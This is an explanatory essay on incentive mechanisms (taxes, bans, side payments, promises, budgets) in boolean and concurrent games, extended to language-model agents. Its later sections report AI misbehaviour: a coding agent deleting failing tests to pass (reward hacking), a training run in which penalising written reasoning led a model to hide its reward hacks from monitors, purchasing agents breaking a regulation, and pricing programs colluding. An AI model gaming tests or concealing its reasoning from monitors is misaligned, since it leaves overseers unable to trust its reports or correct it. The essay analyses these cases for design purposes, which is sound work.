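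A tax can always help in this game, so these tests don't show how often one can help. If every light favors north–south traffic, all the lights reach their goals, and a tax can make that outcome stable. The algorithm also secures only one equilibrium and doesn't check whether others are worse. *Incentive-based search for equilibria in boolean games* (Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues, 2019) reports a much faster algorithm, which can also look for an equilibrium with the highest social welfare.

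### One outcome, four ways to pay for it

In the game where player 2 wants "q or r", setting q true costs 10 and setting r true is free. Player 1 and the principal both want q to be true. The tax of 11 is only one way to achieve that.

| Scheme | Player 1 pays | Player 2's net expense | Principal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| the principal taxes setting r true at 11 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| the principal makes it impossible to set r true | 0 | 10 | 0 |
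| the principal pays player 2 a sum of 11 for setting q true | 0 | −1 | 11 |
| player 1 pays player 2 a sum of 11 for setting q true | 11 | −1 | 0 |

Both players reach their goals in all four cases, so the first measure doesn't distinguish between the schemes. The principal pays nothing under the tax or the ban, but the whole burden falls on player 2, who gains nothing from q. If player 1 pays, the burden falls on the player that wanted the change, as in Coase's bargains.

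### Promises that never fall due

A principal that promises to pay agents may not have to spend anything. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider that can make credible promises to pay the agents but can't charge them, forbid anything or change the rules. The outsider must be able to see what the agents do.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it is alone on the fast one and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of what it would get there alone. The outsider wants them to choose different providers, so it promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 the same amount if both choose the slow one.

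| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs without promises | Payoffs with promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 3 and 3 | 13 and 3 |
| fast | slow | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| slow | fast | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| slow | slow | 2 and 2 | 2 and 12 |

With the promises, agent 1 does better with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one, whatever the other agent does. So they choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing. Promises of just over 1 to agent 1 and just over 4 to agent 2 would also work, and would cost the outsider less if an agent made a mistake.

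This is a stronger result than a good equilibrium, because neither agent has to predict what the other will do. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that are never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse. They prove that the price of implementing a single outcome z is

k(z) = the sum over all agents i of the most that i could gain by leaving z alone.

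The price is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. When both agents use the slow provider, each could gain 4 by leaving, so the outsider would have to pay 8 to get them both to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner gains 1 by talking, so the outsider must pay 2 to keep both silent. A tax of just over 1 on talking also keeps them silent, and nobody pays it. Promises are therefore as cheap as taxes when the desired outcome is already an equilibrium, but more expensive when it is not.

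Promises could also solve the original corridor problem if the robots weighed costs against gains. Suppose passing safely is worth 50 to each robot. If the principal promises 51 to any robot that keeps right while the other keeps left, keeping right is always better, so both robots keep right and the principal never has to pay. A tax of 51 on keeping left would also work. Neither scheme changes the behavior of a robot that puts its goal first.

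The formula makes it easy to calculate the price of one outcome, but a principal may be willing to accept any of several. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) prove in *Game Implementation* that finding the cheapest way to get one of them is NP-hard, even with two players and a budget of zero. An earlier proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that the general problem is NP-hard was wrong. They also proposed a fast algorithm for a variant in which every accepted strategy must remain reasonable to play. Other researchers showed that the algorithm can give poor results, and Chen and colleagues prove that this variant is NP-hard too.

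### Payments between the agents

Agents can also pay each other. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) gives an example in which two agents, a and b, each control a light switch. Agent a wants b's light on, and b wants both lights on. Agent a's cost is 5 with its light on and 4 with it off, while b's cost is 2 either way. Without payments between them, a keeps its light off to save 1, so b misses its goal.

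Before the game, b can offer to bear 3 of a's cost if both lights are on. Agent a then pays 2 for having its light on, b pays 5, and both reach their goals. A tax of just over 1 on keeping a's light off would lead to the same outcome, but a would pay 5 and b only 2. Any offer above 1 would persuade a, so b would rather offer less than 3, which makes the offer of 3 unstable.

Like taxes, such payments can't make an agent give up its goal. They also need somebody willing to pay. If only the manager wants a store room clean, no worker has a reason to pay the cleaner. In 2015, Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues proved in *Tradeoffs between Incentive Mechanisms in Boolean Games* that side payments can stabilize only some of the outcomes that taxes can. The outcome must be an equilibrium of the cost-free game, and what the players who want to stay would lose by leaving must be enough to compensate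 those who would rather leave.

Researchers compared taxes and side payments on random networks, in games that had no equilibrium at first. Side payments could create one in about 80% of the games, and less often in larger networks. Taxes worked in every game, but only because the researchers had built the games so that taxes would work. Where side payments worked, the total sum involved was less than 6% of all costs for either method.

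The 80% figure could overstate what agents would achieve, because it counts every game where suitable payments exist, even if agents would not choose to offer them. It could also be too low, because Levit and colleagues allow only payments tied to one exact outcome. In the "q or r" game, player 1 could avoid such a payment by changing p, which affects nobody. A payment due whenever q is true would not have this loophole.

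#### Sharing a book

For some games, agents can find good side payments quickly. *Efficient Boolean Games Equilibria* (Komarovsky, Levit and colleagues, 2016) considers a network of agents who each want to own a book or have a friend who owns it. Suppose Ann and Bob are friends, each has two other friends who know nobody else in the group, and the book costs 12. Two copies would be enough if Ann and Bob each bought one, but each would rather borrow the other's, so without payments any stable outcome has at least three copies.

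The procedure starts from any outcome and has three steps:

- every agent without access to a copy buys one;
- any agent who could borrow a copy, and on whose copy nobody else depends, stops buying;
- if a remaining buyer could borrow instead, those who depend on that buyer's copy share its cost.

If Ann and Bob both buy, each of their other friends pays 6. Ann and Bob get back the full 12, so they no longer have a reason to stop buying. The four other friends are worse off than when they borrowed for free, but Komarovsky and colleagues prove that the agents' total utility is never lower than in the starting outcome. They also prove that the number of steps grows only with the square of the problem's size. Their proof requires the book to cost everyone the same. Finding the smallest number of copies is still NP-hard, so the quality of the result depends on the starting outcome.

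### Moving resources instead of charging for them

In all of these schemes, an agent can spend as much as it likes. *Electric Boolean games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2015) instead gives each agent a battery, and the agent can't choose actions that need more energy than it has. Energy doesn't otherwise matter to the agent. Before the game, the principal can move energy between agents but can't add any.

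In one example, three agents have 1 unit each, and each controls one variable that costs nothing to set true and 2 units to set false. All of them have to choose true, and none reaches its goal. If the principal gives all 3 units to the first agent, that agent sets its variable false, and two agents reach their goals. All three would reach their goals if every variable were false, but that would take 6 units.

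Redistribution can produce outcomes that no tax can. Suppose two agents each want their own variable to be true, which takes 2 units of a resource, and each has 1 unit. Both variables stay false in equilibrium only because neither agent has enough of the resource. Under a tax, each agent would set its variable true however high the tax was. But a principal can redistribute only if actions consume a resource it controls, and anything it takes from one agent must go to another.

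Harrenstein and colleagues show that the principal needs to consider only finitely many of the infinite ways to divide the energy. If costs and the total are whole numbers and there are n agents, it can limit itself to shares that are multiples of 1/n.

### Rewards under a budget

When the principal pays, it must also judge whether the result is worth the money. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* considers games that never end, in which subsidies give each agent a fixed reward whenever play reaches a given state. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* gives the principal a finite budget to divide among agents and states.

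Najib and Perelli (2024) instead limit what the designer can pay in each round and subtract the payments from the designer's own payoff. The payments can also depend on what has happened so far, and one of their examples shows why that helps. A robot starts at a depot and can reach a delivery point through a left or a right corridor, and it can turn back from either. The right corridor is under repair, so the designer gains 1 whenever the robot is in the left one, and 2 whenever it is at the delivery point. The robot cares only about its average reward, and the designer can pay at most 1 per round.

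| When the designer pays 1 | What the robot does | Robot's average | Designer's average at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | anything | 0 | 0 |
| in the left corridor | goes back and forth between the depot and the left corridor | 1/2 | 0 |
| at the delivery point | delivers through either corridor | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| at the delivery point, if the robot came through the left corridor | delivers through the left corridor | 1/3 | 2/3 |

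If the designer must pay the same whole-number amount every time at a given place, the most it can guarantee is 1/3. If it remembers which corridor the robot used and pays accordingly, it can guarantee 2/3 at no extra cost.

Najib and Perelli show that the design problem can be solved in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. It is much easier than the 2EXPTIME problems with temporal goals because both the agents and the designer care only about averages. The solution is approximate because the exact optimum may require infinite memory, but it can reach any chosen precision.

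### Rules that remove an action

A norm is a rule about what agents may do. A designer can enforce it by punishing violations or by making the forbidden action impossible, for example by having the system refuse the command. The difference matters when agents put their goals first, because they may accept a fine as they would any other tax, but they can't take an action that has been made impossible.

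A ban of this kind solves several problems that no tax could:

- if a player wants p to be true and the principal wants it false, the principal can block setting p true;
- in Matching Pennies, if the player that wants the coins to differ can't show tails, both players show heads and neither can do better;
- if one of the two robots in the original corridor game can't keep left, it keeps right, and the other follows.

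The corridor ban works especially well because it restricts only one robot and both robots still reach their goals. In the first two cases, one player misses its goal, though a small tax can then steer any choices it has left.

But a ban also stops an action when it is worth its harm. If something blocks the right side of the corridor, a robot banned from the left is stuck, whereas a taxed robot would pay and go around. A ban on Pigou's factory would stop units that earn 10 and do 8 of harm, which a tax of 8 would allow. A tax is better if the action is sometimes worth its harm and agents weigh costs against gains, while a ban is better if the action is never acceptable or agents would pay any tax to take it.

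The designer must also be able to enforce the ban. Najib and Perelli point out that sometimes only incentives are practical, as with road charges in London's Ultra Low Emission Zone. If a system can't block an action, it has to detect violations. The 2016 paper *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* has the agents do this themselves, for example by reporting irrelevant posts. If violations are accidental, its mechanism gets the agents to check every action, and there are no violations in equilibrium. If agents gain from breaking the rule, the designer can make violations as rare as it likes but can't eliminate them, presumably because nobody would bother to check if nobody ever broke the rule. Even this works only if penalties can deter the agents.

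## What design questions do these limits raise for AI agents?

A designer choosing between a tax and a ban needs to know how the agents treat costs. The builder of a rescue robot can specify this directly. An agent built on a language model gets most of its priorities from training, and its instructions often include several aims but no guidance on how to weigh them. Researchers have to impose a cost on such an agent to find out how it responds.

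### Buying toner under a fine

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. The assistant must choose one of five vendors for toner cartridges. Its instructions tell it to watch costs and delivery times, and also mention a state regulation that favors vendors with an environmental certificate. The three vendors without a certificate charge $2,800 to $3,100 and deliver within three days. The two certified vendors charge $5,200 and $5,800 and take at least a week, so following the regulation costs at least $2,400 more than choosing the cheapest vendor.

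The researchers varied the wording of the regulation, which could be a command, a neutral statement of fact or a statement that compliance was optional. They also varied the penalty. Some instructions mentioned no fine, and others described

- a fine of $2,400 and an unlikely audit;
- a fine of $4,800 and a possible audit;
- a fine of $7,200 and a likely audit.

An agent that only minimized the company's expected bill would ignore the regulation under the small fine. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance, the fine adds $240 to the expected cost of a choice that saves $2,400. The agent would comply under the large fine, since a 70% chance of paying $7,200 costs $5,040 on average. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified vendor.

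| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral fact, no fine | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% | 72% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |

Qwen 3.5 Flash behaved like an agent that puts the rule first. Five of the twelve models still complied every time when the small fine came with the command. But the same fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. These drops are odd under either theory of how agents treat costs, because fining an action should never make it more attractive.

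Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centers, in which more parents collected their children late after the centers introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for being late. Another, simpler explanation is that the sentence about the fine lowers the cost the agent expects, because it also describes an audit as unlikely. An agent that knows nothing about enforcement may expect something worse than a small chance of paying $2,400. The agent would then still be weighing costs. A baseline that explicitly ruled out a fine would help separate the two explanations.

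Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit the simple trade-off model either. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it chose a certified vendor only 18% of the time, although that was probably the cheaper choice. The slower delivery and the statement that compliance was optional may each have affected its choice more than the money did.

### Penalties that agents actually receive

The purchasing agents only read about a fine, but the agents in *MemeEconomy* (2026) faced an actual penalty. Ten language-model agents competed for karma points by choosing content to post, and harmful posts risked removal. Nine of the ten would have finished with more karma if they had avoided harmful content, so they weren't good at maximizing their score. Agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% after a round without one. The paper concludes that removal does not deter agents from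 posting harmful content.

This comparison is weak evidence if it pools all the agents, as it seems to. If one agent always posts harmful content and has a quarter of its posts removed, and another never posts any, the next choice after a removal is harmful 100% of the time, because only the first agent has posts removed. After a round with no removal, the next choice is harmful 43% of the time. The gap looks like defiance, though neither agent has reacted to anything. A better test would compare each agent's choices after a removal with its own choices after a round without one.

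*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. In one version, players can then pay to punish each other. This option sustains contributions among people, but it brought no gain among language-model agents of any size tested. The agents also chose whom to punish, and not every model targeted the low contributors. Punishing generous players gives nobody a reason to be generous, so the lack of gain may not mean that the agents ignored the punishments.

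None of these experiments shows whether an agent would abandon its task to save money. To test that, researchers could give an agent two ways of finishing a task and the option of giving up. They would first raise the charge on the cheaper way until the agent switched to the other, as both kinds should. Raising both charges together would then eventually make a trade-off agent give up, but never a lexicographic one.

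### An agent that finishes its task at any price

Suppose a coding agent must make all of a program's tests pass and will pay any amount to do so. Fixing the bug costs 50 cents of computing time, and deleting the failing test costs 1 cent. A $1 charge for deleting a test makes the agent fix the bug, because both options achieve its goal and the fix is now cheaper. But if the agent can't find a fix, deleting the test is its only way to succeed, so it will delete the test however high the charge is.

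The developer then has to change either the goal or what the agent can do. If the goal is that all the original tests pass, deleting one no longer helps, and even a tiny charge prevents it. If the developer makes the test files read-only, the agent can't delete any tests. In both cases, an agent that has no fix will miss its goal whatever it does, so only cost affects its choice, and a small charge on further attempts can get it to stop and report the problem. A hard spending limit can also block a heavily taxed shortcut, but it may block an expensive legitimate fix too.

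Both methods require the developer to think of the shortcut in advance. For example, a goal that mentions only deleting tests leaves the agent free to edit them. To discourage shortcuts they haven't anticipated, developers also need some way of noticing them.

### A penalty on what the model wrote

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. They could also penalize a model when the text shows that it is planning a shortcut.

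Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, which earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

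If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who looked only at the model's wording would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacks, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway as the model learned what scored well.

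This penalty was applied in training, which changes the model itself, whereas a tax on a deployed agent changes an action's payoff and leaves the agent's preferences alone. The run was also small and not part of any production model. But the model's incentive resembled that of the cleaner who skips the store room because the manager sees only the hall. It could keep the reward for a hack and avoid the penalty by not writing about the hack. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained its model Claude Mythos Preview against its written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes.

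Google's policy, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, is to avoid training directly against its monitors and to use what they find mainly to fix training environments that allow shortcuts. In tax terms, this removes the action and leaves its trace untaxed. Mowshowitz adds that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so, which discourages hiding even without a tax, at least for now.

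Written reasoning can help a company that runs such agents detect violations. In the toner experiment, the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so someone reading their reasoning could have caught most of them. The share of violations that didn't mention the regulation ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and two of the most compliant models, Mistral and Qwen 3.5, had the highest shares. The model with the fewest violations may therefore not be the easiest to audit.

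Where possible, it is better to charge for a result that the agent can't disguise. For example, anyone can check whether a vendor has a certificate, so a charge on purchases from uncertified vendors doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

### Who pays the charge?

The company would have paid the fine in the toner experiment. A language model has no money of its own, so a charge influences it only if its training or instructions make it take somebody's money into account. If a website starts charging a user 10 cents per request, and the user's agent gets no information about the charge, the agent will make as many requests as before.

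But the user sees the bill and can choose another agent. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats this choice as a separate game. The players are the people or companies that deploy agents, and their payoffs include the cost of training and running those agents.

In their example, two companies use agents to negotiate a contract. Each company picks a strong or a cheap model, and company 2 also decides whether to give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Strong models and the tool both increase what the companies can gain together, but they cost more. The tool also shifts bargaining power to company 2. The table lists invented payoffs, with company 1's first.

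| Company 2's choice | Company 1 picks the strong model | Company 1 picks the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| strong model, no tool | 3.91 and 4.23 | 4.84 and 2.24 |
| cheap model, no tool | 3.41 and 4.81 | 4.62 and 3.85 |
| strong model with the tool | 2.82 and 4.64 | 4.05 and 2.36 |
| cheap model with the tool | 2.51 and 5.04 | 3.90 and 3.90 |

Company 1 always does best with the cheap model, and company 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each company therefore gets 3.90, although both would get more with strong models and no tool. If the platform that hosts the negotiation forbids the tool, both companies still choose cheap models. Company 2's payoff falls by 0.05, but the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table.

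A tax can produce the same outcome. When company 1 uses the cheap model, company 2 gains only 0.05 from the tool, so a tax of 0.06 is enough to make company 2 drop it, and nobody pays the tax. A Pigovian tax would be 0.72, the amount of harm company 2's use of the tool does to company 1.

Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a ban as a charge with an arbitrarily large penalty. That is true for the companies in their paper, which weigh costs against gains, but it would not be true for an agent that puts its task first. Charging the owner of such an agent may still help, because a charge can change which agent the owner deploys even if it can't change what the agent does.

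The toner experiment suggests that this choice matters. Average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the twelve models, so a company that had to pay for violations could avoid many of them by switching models. It would have to test the models itself, because neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted which ones would comply. The charge would affect developers only if enough customers switched.

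Someone must also be able to collect the tax. According to Madmon and Tennenholtz, this is plausible on commercial platforms that already bill per request or by the amount of text a model processes. Open-source and decentralized systems often have no authority that could impose a charge.

### Agents with habits

Owners are people, and people don't always pick the best option. Language models don't either, as the karma tournament shows. The second half of Hyland's thesis replaces perfectly rational agents with agents for which changing a habit takes effort. For a single choice, the probability that an agent takes action a is proportional to

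P₀(a) · exp(β · u(a)),

where P₀(a) is how often the agent takes the action out of habit and u(a) is its expected utility, given what the others do. The number β measures how strongly the agent responds to utility. As β grows, its choices approach those of a perfectly rational agent.

Suppose a commuter drives on 90% of days and takes the train on 10%, although both are equally good. With a tax of t on driving, the ratio of driving to train days becomes 9 · exp(−βt). If β is 1, a tax of about 2.2 gets the commuter to take the train on half of days, and a tax of about 4.4 raises that to 90%. A perfectly rational commuter who was indifferent between the two would take the train every day under any positive tax.

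No finite tax makes this commuter take the train every day. Strong implementation, which requires the objective to be true in every equilibrium, is therefore too strict a standard for agents like this one. The designer can only ask how often the objective will be true and how much it would cost to make it true more often.

Hyland writes that a tax can also change an agent's habits. If the commuter's habit shifts to taking the train on 90% of days, the government could drop the tax and the commuter would still take the train that often. But agents may get used to an incentive and respond to it less, so the designer would have to keep adjusting it. Hyland leaves open when each of these happens.

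### Designers who make mistakes

Agents may also fail to understand an incentive. An agent that can't follow a dynamic tax whose rates depend on a long history can't respond to it as the designer intended, just as a worker can't respond as intended to a contract they don't understand. *Adaptive Incentive Engineering in Citizen-Centric AI* (Koohy, Buermann et al., 2024) points out that even a mechanism in which honest reporting is each user's best strategy fails if users don't realize this and try to gain by misreporting. The paper calls for researchers to design simpler incentives and test them with real users.

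The designer's understanding is limited too. Hyland gives the example of governments that tried to reduce pests by paying people for each one they handed in, which gave some of them a reason to breed more. The payment rewarded handing pests in rather than reducing their number, an error similar to penalizing a model for what it writes. Incentives can also conflict, which the economist Uri Gneezy calls "mixed signals". The toner instructions are a simple case because they called for both low costs and an expensive certificate.

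Programs that set incentives can also cause problems. Koohy and colleagues note that a poorly designed pricing program for shared rides could raise fares sharply during a natural disaster. They also cite research in which pricing programs trained by reinforcement came to collude without communicating. A designer who lets a program set the taxes therefore has to supervise that program as well as the agents it taxes.

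### Who sets the objective?

Taxes can serve a harmful objective just as well as a good one. Hyland lists three less visible ways a designer can also influence agents, which are changing their beliefs, their preferences, and their environment. Preferences include the effects of attention as well as those of charges and rewards.

In Hyland's model of attention, a person scores each option on several features and gives more weight to the features that are on their mind. Suppose three jobs score 9, 5 and 2 for pay, and 2, 5 and 9 for free time. An adviser can get the person to choose the first job by talking about pay, or the third by talking about free time, but can't get them to choose the second. Whatever the weights, the second job scores 5 overall and one of the others scores at least 5.5. Hyland gives a fast algorithm for checking whether any choice of emphasis would make a given option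 win.

The adviser largely determines the choice without saying anything false or charging anything. A tax is more open because it appears on a bill. Hyland considers the line between manipulation and useful advice blurry, and warns that more effective incentives may leave people with less autonomy.

Koohy and colleagues study services such as shared transport and charging points for electric cars, and they want the people affected to have a say in the incentives. Fairness is hard to define for these services. Wealthier neighborhoods may demand better transport and be able to pay for it, so a scheme that follows demand can unintentionally favor them. Charging different prices for the same ride may also make users distrust the service.

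One of their proposals is to let users set their own ethical preferences within socially acceptable bounds. For example, one passenger in a self-driving car might put the safety of the people inside first, while another might count pedestrians equally. But like the neighbours of Pigou's factory, pedestrians have no say in a choice that affects them, so somebody else has to set bounds that protect them. Koohy and colleagues suggest flexible forms of democracy for such decisions, but don't work out how people would vote on an incentive scheme or who could overrule the result.
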